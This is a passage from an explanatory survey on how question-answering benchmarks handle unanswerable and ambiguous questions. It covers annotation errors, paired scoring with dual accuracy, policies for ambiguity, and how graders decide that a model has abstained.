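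To catch this problem, evaluators can ask a strong model the question without the evidence. Before building MM-UPD, Miyai and colleagues removed questions that GPT-4 answered correctly without seeing the image, and then removed others they found by hand. Together, the two steps cut 13% of the original questions. If they had kept these questions and swapped the images, a model could have worked out the answers to some of the "unanswerable" items from the text.

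Readers can also fill the gap with a sensible default. If a problem asks for the chance that a coin lands heads and omits the word "fair", most people will answer one half. In the boots problem, a reader might assume that the shopper is choosing between equally expensive purchases and answer $99. This assumption is weaker, but it isn't absurd. Human validation can show which gaps people fill in the same way. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired new workers to answer all the development and test questions, mixing answerable and unanswerable ones, and collected an average of 4.8 answers per question. They also inspected 100 supposedly unanswerable questions and found that 7% had answers.

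In other cases, the answer is in a different document. *IIRC* (2020) pairs passages with the pages they link to. One question is who was mayor of New York City when the ship *Italia* moved to the Genoa–New York route. The linked page names only the current mayor, so the question is unanswerable from the pages supplied, but a list of past mayors would answer it. The remedy is to specify in the label which evidence it applies to ("unanswerable from these pages") and to recheck the labels before giving models a search tool.

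Finally, an unanswerable question may become answerable. SelfAware's analysts could use search engines, but their agreement that a question was unanswerable shows only that they could not find an answer at the time. The question about transport in 2050 will have an answer by then, and a scientific dispute may be settled much sooner. Evaluators should date these labels and review them before each new use, since a newer model's training data may include a discovery that is missing from the answer key.

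### When annotators miss the answer

Natural Questions annotators often mark "no answer" when there is one. The pages average about 131 paragraphs, so an annotator can easily overlook a sentence. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) describes the official scoring rule, which counts a question as unanswerable if fewer than two annotators found an answer. This prevents one annotator's mistake from making a question count as answerable, but it also means a question is labeled unanswerable when only one of five annotators finds the correct answer.

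Questions that every annotator marks as unanswerable can still have answers. The 8% of missed answers that Asai and Choi found, mentioned earlier, came from such questions. One was who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*, and the answer, Vivica A. Fox, is on the film's Wikipedia page. On 35 questions of this kind, the output of the system they tested differed from the "unanswerable" label 48.6% of the time. In some of these cases, the system had found a correct answer that the annotators had missed, but it was scored as wrong.

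Annotators also miss answers in other languages. When an expert reviewed labels in *TyDi QA* (2020), a dataset of questions in 11 languages, every error involving a "no answer" label was a missed answer. *TyDi QA* recommends collecting three annotations per question. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), which covers languages of West Asia and North Africa, does this for its development and test questions. If two annotators find an answer and one does not, the scoring ignores the "no answer" label. The procedure also guards against the opposite mistake. For one Azerbaijani question, one annotator chose a plausible answer that the article did not support.

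The opposite mistake, labeling an unanswerable question as answerable, can also be common. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators re-examined questions from two datasets that were already labeled "yes" or "no". They judged 9% of the questions in one dataset and 13% in the other to be unanswerable, so a model that correctly abstained on those questions would lose credit. One asked whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage never mentioned Australia.

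Other labels are hard to interpret. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) examined 100 "unanswerable" searches from Natural Questions and found that 20% were not questions, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". A model might give a helpful reply about the tour, and counting it as an invented answer would be misleading.

### Why pairs are stronger

If the answerable and unanswerable questions in a test differ in topic, style or difficulty, a model's results may reflect those differences. Paired items avoid this because they differ in only one detail, like the uranium and polonium questions about Curie. If a model solves the original boots problem but also gives a price in the altered version, poor arithmetic can't explain the second answer. Pairing also limits clues in the wording, as long as the altered version reads as naturally as the original.

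In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), Majmudar and Filatova applied this design to 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new sentences. Deleting one example can make some questions unanswerable. For example, in a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), which two questions require.

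To find such examples, Majmudar and Filatova defined the Question Damage Score:

*D*<sub>Q</sub>(*j*) = the number of questions that need a word found in example *j* and in no other example

Deleting the Pali example therefore damages at least two questions. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one example whose deletion would damage a question. Majmudar and Filatova made two altered versions of each puzzle, one without the highest-scoring example and one without a randomly chosen example. They told three models to reply "N/A" whenever the examples were insufficient.

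The models rarely abstained on an altered puzzle that they had attempted in its original form. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never did so, Gemini 3 Flash did so twice and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 21 times. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so they did not depend on how the puzzle was damaged. In 21 puzzles, Gemini judged the altered version unsolvable but did at least as well on it as on the original, and in seven of these it did strictly better.

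These results don't prove that the models invented answers or remembered the published ones. The score treats each whole word as a unit, but a solver may be able to reconstruct a missing word from parts that appear in other examples. The three models each called between 23 and 33 of the targeted versions of the 46 vulnerable puzzles unsolvable. Accuracy also covers the whole puzzle, including questions that the deletion left intact. If a model had already failed the damaged question in the original, its score would stay the same. Comparing only the replies to the damaged questions would be more informative.

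### Dual accuracy

MM-UPD builds and scores its questions in pairs. Its dual accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers the standard question correctly and handles the unsolvable one correctly. The table applies this rule to three hypothetical models and 100 pairs (200 questions).

| Model | Answerable versions correct | Unanswerable versions correct | Accuracy on all 200 | Dual accuracy |
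|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers | 80% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Abstains selectively | 80% | 70% | 75% | 50% to 70% |

A test containing only the unanswerable versions would give the first model a perfect score. Even on the full set, plain accuracy ranks it above the model that answers 80 questions correctly. Both models score zero on dual accuracy. The third model's dual accuracy depends on how many of its errors fall in the same pairs. It fails 20 answerable and 30 unanswerable versions, so it succeeds on 70 pairs if these failures overlap as much as possible and on 50 if they don't overlap at all.

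In Miyai and colleagues' experiments, CogVLM chose "None of the above" even for most standard questions when told to choose it if every option was wrong. The model answered 71.5% of the standard questions correctly when the prompt only asked for a letter. With the added instruction, its dual accuracy on questions with a missing correct option was only 3.8%. Dual accuracy counts a pair of questions as correct only if the model answers the standard version correctly and recognizes that the other version has no correct option.

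LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.4% of the standard questions correctly, but its dual accuracy was only 0.6% when the prompt did not mention abstaining. Adding "None of the above" to the options raised this to 38.8%. Much of its apparent inability to recognise unsolvable questions therefore came from the lack of an option to abstain.

Dual accuracy does not show which half of a pair a model failed, so evaluators should also report accuracy on the answerable and unanswerable versions separately. Labeling errors also lower the highest attainable score. If 7% of the unanswerable versions had answers, as in Rajpurkar and colleagues' sample, a model that handled every question correctly would score 93%.

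## Rules for ambiguous and underspecified questions

Ambiguous and underspecified questions have several possible answers rather than none, so test makers have to decide whether to count a reply that gives only one of them as correct. That decision can change a model's score by 30 percentage points for the same replies.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a real Google search that is unclear in three ways. "The championship" could refer to several competitions, the richest club can change from year to year, and "richest" has no fixed measure. The paper's categories differ in detail from those in *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), but most examples in both papers fit one of four kinds.

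| What is unclear | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" | The football team or the baseball team |
| Time | "Who was the president?" | Any year |
| Scope or precision | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle |
| The asker's aim | "Recommend the best smartwatches available in 2023" | Best by price, battery life or some other standard |

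Ambiguity of reference is the easiest to handle because a test maker can usually list the alternatives. Time is a problem even when the asker has a definite moment in mind. "Who is the current champion?" means the champion on the day of asking, so the answer key needs a date, and a closed-book model should state the year its answer applies to. When the scope is unclear, several answers can be true at once. Fighting happened both in "Europe" and on "the Western Front", for example, so the key has to specify how precise an answer must be. When the aim is unclear, there may be no complete list of readings, and often only the asker can say which one they meant.

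Some questions have several valid readings that all lead to the same answer. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) describes a small manual check of questions from two datasets. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, every valid reading led to the answer in the key. For StrategyQA, about a third of the valid readings led to a different answer. Only questions whose answer depends on the reading need a special grading rule, so test makers should compare the answers to each reading before they label a question ambiguous.

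### How often search questions have several answers

The best-known estimate of how common ambiguous questions are comes from AmbigQA, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2020. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to Google queries from Natural Questions, and more than half of the queries had several. Su and Cardie randomly sampled 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which 575 were labeled "ambiguous". Annotators had split these into an average of 4.3 more specific questions each.

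This estimate is probably high. Huang and colleagues did not use AmbigQA's labels to choose their classifier, except for a few they had checked by hand. They argue that annotators applied inconsistent thresholds, and that searching Wikipedia for every possible answer produces much finer distinctions than a reader would normally make.

*A²Search* (2025) gives a newer estimate based on a different definition. It counts a question only if at least one of five models gave an alternative answer that an automatic check found to be supported by evidence. By this measure, 12.7% of Natural Questions items have valid alternative answers. The figure ranges from 7.0% for the quiz dataset TriviaQA to 19.7% for MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. These figures are likely to be low, since they miss any reading that none of the models adopted.

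Huang and colleagues instead used a language model to classify the questions, and it labelled 15.9% of TriviaQA and 53.4% of FRAMES, another dataset of multi-step questions, as underspecified. However, the classifier agreed with existing labels only 71% to 77% of the time. With an error rate of about one question in four, it could flag 16% of a dataset that contained no underspecified questions. It also flagged some questions for reasons unrelated to their wording. One asked who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier's stated reason was that accounts of the father's death conflict, which is a problem with the evidence.

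### Five policies

An evaluation can drop ambiguous questions, rewrite them, accept any valid reading, require all readings, or require a clarifying question.

Dropping ambiguous questions leaves a test of factual recall, which suits comparisons of models' knowledge. SimpleQA excludes them at the writing stage by requiring each question to have a single answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), a paper on estimating models' uncertainty, keeps AmbigQA's ambiguous questions but removes those on which annotators disagreed about whether there were several readings. After further trimming, 830 ambiguous and 830 unambiguous questions remain. Removing borderline cases gives cleaner labels, but it probably also makes ambiguity easier to detect than in ordinary searches.

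Rewriting keeps the topic of a real question but adds the missing detail. The rewritten question tests knowledge of the interpretation used in the answer key, and it suits recall tests that need to cover what people ask about. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the flagged questions and then answer each other's rewrites. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 37.0 to 57.3 and Gemini's from 38.8 to 50.0. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o gained 7.8 points and Gemini lost 1.6.

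Huang and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from unclear questions, though they describe the gains from rewriting the questions as an upper bound. The rewriting models had access to the answer key. They rarely copied words from the answers but could have added other details that made the questions easier.

Rewriting an ambiguous question can also preserve a doubtful answer key. For the question about the richest club in the Championship, the key gives Manchester City, while GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The Championship is the second division of English football, and Manchester City was in the first when Natural Questions appeared in 2019. A rewrite that leads to the key's answer has to abandon the usual meaning of "Championship".

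Accepting answers to any valid reading avoids this dependence on one person's interpretation. A TriviaQA question asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride". The answer key lists Mendelssohn, and Gemini answered Wagner. These are different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner, so this policy credits both answers. It suits casual questions, where a wrong guess about the intended reading does little harm. But it gives full credit to "Wagner" alone, which doesn't tell the asker which piece he wrote.

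The grader also has to know when a question is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses separate grading instructions for questions with one answer, questions with several answers and ambiguous questions. Under the single-answer instructions, a reply that offers several different candidates is incorrect. If a test maker mistakenly puts an ambiguous question in the single-answer group, a careful reply that covers both readings will therefore be marked incorrect, while a lucky guess can be marked correct.

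Requiring an answer for every reading rewards thoroughness. In *MARCH* (2025), each question has two short answers, one per reading, and a longer answer that combines them. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) contains 1,800 ambiguous questions, averaging 10.3 correct answers each, and tests whether models give complete answers. This policy suits reference and research work, where missing a reading could have serious consequences. It suits a voice assistant poorly because the number of answers multiplies quickly. A question with two unclear details, each open to three readings, can need nine answers.

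A clarifying question lets the user say which reading they meant. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) introduced a dataset of 5,653 ambiguous questions for testing this in three stages: detecting the ambiguity, asking a question that separates the readings, and answering after the user replies. The policy suits conversations in which acting on the wrong reading would be expensive, such as booking a flight. It doesn't work when a program sends questions in bulk and nobody is there to reply.

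### One set of replies, several scores

Suppose a test has 100 questions. Seventy are clear, and the model answers them all correctly. The other 30 have two readings each. For each of these, the model picks one reading without saying so and answers it correctly, and its reading matches the one in the answer key 18 times.

| Rule | Credit on the 30 ambiguous questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the key's reading | 18 | 88% |
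| Drop ambiguous questions | Not counted | 100% of 70 |
| Rewrite to fit the key's reading | 18 to 30 | 88% to 100% |
| Accept any valid reading | 30 | 100% |
| Require all readings | 0 | 70% |
| Require the model to flag the ambiguity or ask | 0 | 70% |

The rewriting row gives a range because the replies don't show whether the model knows the key's answer to the 12 questions it read differently. The range also assumes that the model would still get the other 18 right.

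A test maker who has no policy for ambiguous questions ends up counting only the reading in the answer key. The resulting score of 88% depends partly on chance, because the same replies would have scored 82% if the key had contained the other reading of all 30 questions.

The rule can also reverse a ranking. A second model might ask for clarification on all 30 ambiguous questions and on 10 of the clear ones. If the test requires models to flag ambiguity, the second model scores 90% and the first scores 70%. If only the answer key's reading counts and a clarifying question earns nothing, the second model scores 60% and the first scores 88%. Readers can't interpret either ranking unless the report states the rule for ambiguous questions alongside accuracy.

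### What clarifying questions cost

Language models seldom ask for clarification unless told to. Su and Cardie tested 10 models, all from before 2026, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified over half of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When just told to answer, they asked a clarifying question in at most about 5% of cases, and even less often when they also received relevant documents.

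Su and Cardie interpret this gap as models knowing that a question is ambiguous but not showing it. The evidence that the models know this is weaker than it looks. Most models did noticeably worse on unambiguous questions, which suggests that they tended to call questions ambiguous whenever someone raised the possibility. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency, recognising about 90% of the unambiguous questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

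Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, measured what happens when a model asks for clarification. They gave a simulated user a short list of preferences that together settle an ambiguous request, such as which of two people with the same name the user means. The simulated user could reveal only what was on that list, and replied to any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment". If the model answered the wrong reading of the request, the simulated user corrected it.

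The table shows averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA questions. In the last column, a clean conversation is one with no wrong assumption, repeated question or irrelevant question. The figures for irrelevant questions are weighted, with a heavier penalty later in the conversation.

| Instruction to the model | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
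|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Prompt refined using earlier mistakes | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions removed about two thirds of its wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversations. Final accuracy fell slightly, from 63.5% to 59.8%. In some conversations, the model kept drawing finer distinctions within a point the user had already settled. For requests to draw charts from data, however, the same instruction raised the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%. A table limits the possible readings of a request, so there is less to ask about.

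The test design makes guessing look worse than it would be in practice. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading, and weighted the readings equally. A model that always chose the same reading of a question would be right the first time in about 31% of conversations, almost exactly GPT-5.4's rate of clean conversations without instructions. Real users mean some readings more often than others. If nine in ten people who ask about a film mean the latest version, a model that assumes so will usually be right.

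### Answering a different question

In April 2026, Gourabathina and colleagues argued that when a model answers when it should have abstained, it has usually answered a different question from the one it received. For example, it may have supplied a missing detail, accepted a false premise, or turned a question about one person into one about what people generally do.

Their method, Trace Inversion, tries to recover that other question in three steps:

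1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. A language model sees only the reasoning and reconstructs the question that it most likely answers.
3. Three checks compare the reconstructed question with the original. One measures how similar the two sentences are as numerical vectors, another asks a language model whether they match in intent and context, and the last uses a safety model to test whether the original supports the reconstruction. If at least two checks find a mismatch, the system abstains.

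One original question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asks, "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" The text doesn't contain the answer. The question reconstructed from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning asked who was "more likely" to be uncomfortable, which invites an answer based on a stereotype about age. The safety model detected this small change, but the vector comparison did not.

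Gourabathina and colleagues tested Trace Inversion with four models on nine datasets. They measured how often it made the right decision, which meant abstaining when the model's answer would have been wrong and letting the answer through when it would have been right. It beat all five competing methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, with a reported average improvement of 8.7% over the best competitor. On average, it made the right decision 73.2% of the time.

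These results only partly concern ambiguity, because only three of the nine datasets mix answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer. On those three, the method was right 78.4%, 66.6% and 64.5% of the time. The lowest figure is for BBQ, the source of the taxi question, and is not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. On the other datasets, abstaining correctly means catching ordinary mistakes. The theory is less convincing there, because a model that gives the wrong date for Kalai's birthday has still understood the question.

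The method also can't distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones. If a model interprets "the Giants" as the football team, the reconstructed question will probably mention football, whether or not the asker meant that team. But filling in such details is also part of understanding what people say.

### Guessing as ordinary cooperation

Huang and colleagues point out that speakers routinely rely on listeners to fill gaps from context and shared knowledge. In 1975, the philosopher H. P. Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which people try to say as much as the situation needs and no more. On this view, a model that answers the likeliest reading of a question does what a sensible person would. Someone who asks when the First World War broke out wants to hear "1914", and would be annoyed to be asked whether they meant the political or the military outbreak.

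Whether a guess is sensible depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. If the model's preferred reading is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *w* and a clarifying question costs *c*, then asking is better when

(1 − *p*) × *w* > *c*

In the worked example, the model matched the key on 18 of 30 ambiguous questions, so *p* is 0.6 if the key reflects what the askers meant. If the penalty for a wrong guess is five times the penalty *c* for asking a clarifying question, guessing has an expected penalty of 2*c* and the model should ask. At *p* = 0.9, the expected penalty falls to 0.5*c* and the model should answer.

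In practice, a model has to estimate *p*, which is hard. Dutta and colleagues tried a method that samples several interpretations of a request and asks for clarification only if they vary enough. On AmbigQA, it led to slightly more wrong assumptions than giving GPT-5.4 no instructions (0.86 per conversation against 0.81), although it helped a little on two other datasets.

In RPCBench, Chen and colleagues count a model as failing if it treats a recommendation request that lacks a necessary detail as an ordinary one. Under one of their definitions, a request is underspecified if an omitted detail leaves several items that fit. On the cooperative view, some of these may not be real failures, because people who ask for a film recommendation usually expect the assistant to choose among several that fit. But cooperation doesn't excuse distorting or overgeneralising the supplied data, which replies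 to underspecified requests did 42.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 18% for other kinds of fault.

Instead of guessing or asking, a model can often answer the most likely reading and say which one it chose: "The football Giants last made the playoffs in [year]. If you meant the baseball team, it was [other year]." The asker gets an answer at once and can see the assumption behind it. This reply deserves full credit when a test accepts any valid reading, requires answers to both readings, or requires the model to flag the ambiguity, but a strict single-answer grader would mark it wrong. Dutta and colleagues' test does not reward it either, because they count each answer in the reply as a separate assumption.

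Sometimes the prompt contains no sign that a second reading matters. In the OpenAI paper on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues concede that their definition of an error doesn't cover such cases. In their example, a user asks about phones and means land lines, but the model answers about mobile phones. The definition considers only the prompt and the reply, so it leaves out any intention the user didn't state. By the same reasoning, the 12 replies in the worked example that missed the answer key's reading are not errors, since each correctly answers a reasonable reading of the prompt. They become errors only if the test counts the asker's unstated intention, and in that case the model needs some way to find out what the asker meant.

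## How a grader decides that a model has abstained

A reply such as "probably 1898" is not clearly an answer or an abstention. Every test needs a rule for grading such replies, and the rule affects the number of abstentions and errors in the results.

### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA avoids many difficult cases by requiring each question to have a single answer that does not change over time, so the grader mainly has to check whether a reply contains a known name, date or number. To enforce this requirement, Wei and colleagues ran automatic checks on draft questions and sent faulty ones back to their writers. A second person also answered each question and confirmed that it met the requirement. The supporting sources had to include at least two different websites.

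The grader marks a reply "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It marks a reply "incorrect" if any part contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively, and "not attempted" if the reply lacks the full answer but contradicts nothing. The table applies these rules to the question "When did Marie Curie discover polonium?", whose reference answer is 1898.

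| Reply | Grade | Grade if the model had said 1896 instead of 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| "1898" | Correct | Incorrect |
| "Probably 1898" | Correct | Incorrect |
| "1898 or 1902" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I can't confirm the date without a source" | Not attempted | Does not apply |
| "I don't know, but I would guess 1898" | Correct | Incorrect |

The grader ignores how confident the model sounds. If a model says "I don't know" and then guesses, the grader treats the guess like any other answer, so warning the user that the answer may be wrong doesn't improve the model's score. The grader marks a response that offers two dates as incorrect because one of them contradicts the answer key, which stops models from earning credit by listing candidates. A request for clarification counts as not attempted.

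The rules are less consistent for partial answers. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the grader's instructions count "Malia" as incorrect, but count a reply that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other child as not attempted. By the written definition, both could be not attempted, since neither contradicts the key. The difference seems to be that "Malia" alone implies a complete answer. Adding "around" to a number can also change the grade. If the key is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" is not attempted. One example breaks the grader's own rule on precision by accepting 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73.

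### What the model is expected to know

FACTS Parametric is a closed-book test with 2,104 questions based on what people search for. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, adapted SimpleQA's grader for it and added an "unknown" grade for when the grader cannot tell whether a reply matches the answer key. They graded each reply three times and averaged the results. Their "hedging rate" is the share of replies graded not attempted, so it measures abstention, not the use of words like "probably".

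The main score is the share of correct replies, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.0% and GPT-5 scored 55.7%. But GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% of questions and o3 on only 1.9%. Of the questions they answered, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%.

Giving no credit for abstention makes sense if the model ought to know the answer. Cheng and colleagues required every answer to appear in Wikipedia, which models very likely saw in training. But they also chose less popular topics and kept only questions that five open models had failed. A model may have seen such a fact without retaining it, and then "I don't know" is an accurate reply.

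*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions meant to be answerable only by experts, so a model isn't expected to know the answers. It gives partial answers a separate grade. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The test's main index counts both partial answers and abstentions as zero.

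This fourth grade also affects the test's hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct. Suppose a model gives 40 correct, 10 partial and 30 incorrect answers and abstains 20 times. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. If the grader counted the partial answers as incorrect, the rate would be 40/60, or 67%.

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine historical dates they know, for example to decide whether penicillin was discovered before the First World War ended. The prompt tells the model to reply "insufficient evidence" if it is genuinely uncertain. The marking rules count that reply as wrong for real facts from the model's training period and right for invented people or places.

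The rule therefore assumes that a model should know any real fact from before its training cut-off. Yu and colleagues check this assumption for the combined questions by counting a question only if the model has already given each of the dates correctly in several wordings. Missing knowledge is then an unlikely reason for abstaining. They have no such check for the individual dates, so a model that never learned a date gets the same mark for admitting that it doesn't know as for inventing an answer. This scoring is a form of forced answering, even though the prompt appears to permit abstention.

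The rule for fictional entities is sensible, but the automatic grader did not follow it. In a sample of 50 replies to questions about such entities, the grader rejected 46 that a human reviewer accepted, because the answer key contained a fictional name and "insufficient evidence" did not match it. Yu and colleagues left these questions out of their main results. Test makers can avoid the problem by entering "no answer" in the key.

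### How the prompt changes the number of abstentions

A prompt can leave abstention unmentioned, permit it, instruct the model to abstain when unsure, or supply a fixed reply for abstaining. The wording can change the abstention rate by tens of percentage points, so results from tests with different prompts are hard to compare.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested two reasoning models with and without an instruction to first check whether the question contained enough information and point out anything missing. On questions that lacked information, the instruction raised abstention from 18.6% to 52.7% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 21.1% to 65.8% for a Qwen3 model. The instruction also included a request for short answers, which may explain part of the increase.

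Permission to abstain is weaker than an instruction because it doesn't specify when abstaining is preferable to guessing. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the AA-Omniscience prompt makes the preference explicit by stating that it is "better" to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. But the prompt also requires only the answer, with no explanation, which leaves little room for a qualified reply.

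A fixed option for abstaining makes abstentions easy to count, but some models choose it too often, as CogVLM did with "None of the above" in the image tests described earlier.

Even instructions that don't concern abstention can matter. Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same 122 questions in three formats. The model had already shown that it knew the dates involved. The first two columns of figures are from their paper, and the last two are calculated from the first two.

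| Format | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged answer with brief reasoning | 26.2% | 3.3% | 70.5% | 27% |
| Tagged answer only | 19.7% | 25.4% | 54.9% | 26% |
| Plain text | 15.6% | 45.9% | 38.5% | 29% |

The format greatly changed how often the model answered but barely changed how often its answers were right. The first format had the highest plain accuracy, but it also produced almost twice as many wrong answers as plain text. The comparison is somewhat noisy because a program had to guess which line of a plain-text reply contained the answer. Yu and colleagues used the first format for their main results because it produced the fewest abstentions.

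### How often graders disagree with people

To check an automatic grader, researchers usually have people label a sample of replies and count how often the labels match. Some agreement happens by chance, so many studies also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching labels, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a check on 100 replies, of which an automatic detector labelled 43 as abstentions and most human reviewers labelled 33. This makes *p*<sub>e</sub> equal to 0.43 × 0.33 + 0.57 × 0.67 = 0.524. With *p*<sub>o</sub> at 0.84, kappa is 0.664.

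The direction of the errors matters more than either figure. In 13 of the 16 disagreements, the detector reported an abstention where the reviewers saw an answer. In most of these cases, the detector gave too much weight to hedging, and some of the replies discussed missing information at length before giving a definite answer. The detector overstated the abstention rate in this sample by 10 percentage points. This would make a model look more careful than it is on unanswerable questions and too cautious on answerable ones.

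*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, found errors in the same direction. It also had to revise its grader to recognise partial abstention, where an agent refuses the problematic step but completes the safe ones. When choosing their grader, Kirichenko and colleagues also had people label replies as full, partial or no abstention.

| Check | What the grader decides | Replies | Agreement with people | Main error |
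|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | One of three grades | 300 | 99.3% | Not reported |
| *AgentAbstain* | Abstention or not | 200 | 98.0% | False abstentions (all 4) |
| Gu and colleagues | Abstention or not | 300 | 96.3% | Not reported |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | Abstention or not | 100 | 84.0% | False abstentions (13 of 16) |
| Yu and colleagues | Match with the key or not | 225 | 70.7% | Rejected good answers |

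These percentages can't be used to rank the graders because the samples differ in difficulty. Yu and colleagues deliberately included many replies likely to cause disagreement, while Wei and colleagues read 100 replies from each grade and say they did not do a formal study.

A grader with high overall agreement can also have a high error rate for one grade. When a third person answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect, but 15 of those were right. If a model answers nearly every question correctly, the grader's mistakes could likewise make up a large share of the model's reported errors.

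Grading errors can also distort comparisons between models. In Yu and colleagues' sample, the grader accepted 72% of DeepHermes-3's answers that the human reviewer considered right, but only 24% of Qwen2.5's.

Some studies compare automatic graders with each other. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three language models agreed on whether a model had abstained 92.3% of the time on average. They could still all misread a hedged answer in the same way.

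### Telling the grader what to expect

Gu and colleagues' abstention grader receives the question, the reference answer, the model's reply and a label stating whether the model should abstain. The label could influence the verdict on unclear replies. If a model's reply is "the information is limited, but probably 12", the grader might count it as an abstention when the model should abstain and as an answer when it should not, and either error would improve the model's results.

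The grader disagreed with people on only 11 of 300 replies (96.3% agreement), which suggests that any such effect is small overall. But clear replies probably made up most of the sample, and the bias would mainly affect unclear ones. Gu and colleagues do not report a test with the label hidden.

Graders respond to visible labels in a related task. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) asked language models to rate, from 0 to 10, a program's decisions about whether two database entries describe the same thing. They then reversed the displayed decision and left the evidence unchanged. The rating moved by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the test. A good grader should change its rating when the decision it is rating changes, so this doesn't prove bias. But an abstention grader judges whether a reply commits to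 an answer, which doesn't depend on what the model should have done, so the label shouldn't change its verdict. Evaluators could grade the same replies with the label shown, hidden and reversed, and treat any consistent difference as bias.

The wording of the grader's instructions also affects which answers count as abstentions. During training, Gu and colleagues used a grader that counted "a number or formula with variables" as a failure to abstain. In the boots problem described earlier, this grader would penalise "$99 plus the unstated difference", a conditional answer that Tong and colleagues rank above abstention. The grader was also given only the last two paragraphs of the final answer, so it could miss an abstention stated earlier.

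### Safety refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable output

A model may leave a question unanswered for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. One question in FACTS Parametric is about the boiling point of triphosgene, a toxic chemical. If a model refused to answer on safety grounds, the reply would count as "not attempted" under SimpleQA's definitions, just as an admission of ignorance would. The abstention rate would then depend partly on the model's safety rules.

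A reply that is cut off at the model's length limit before it gives an answer also fits SimpleQA's definition of "not attempted". Yu and colleagues instead count any output without an extractable answer as incorrect. The same failure can therefore raise the abstention rate in one test and the error rate in another.

In Yu and colleagues' main test, at least 99% of replies contained the closing tag that their program looked for. But when they reviewed 251 apparent failures on two smaller sets of questions, they attributed 70 (28%) to formatting or scoring problems in replies whose reasoning was largely correct. Evaluators should count safety refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable output separately, and rerun the technical failures where possible.

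### Why over-abstention needs its own figure

A program that always abstained would score zero on AA-Omniscience's main index, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. To detect this strategy, evaluators need to report over-abstention, the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains.

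Gu and colleagues trained models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and their results show how the two rates can rise together. The table gives the results for their DeepSeek model.

| Method | Abstained when information was missing | Abstained when information was sufficient | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 18.6% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
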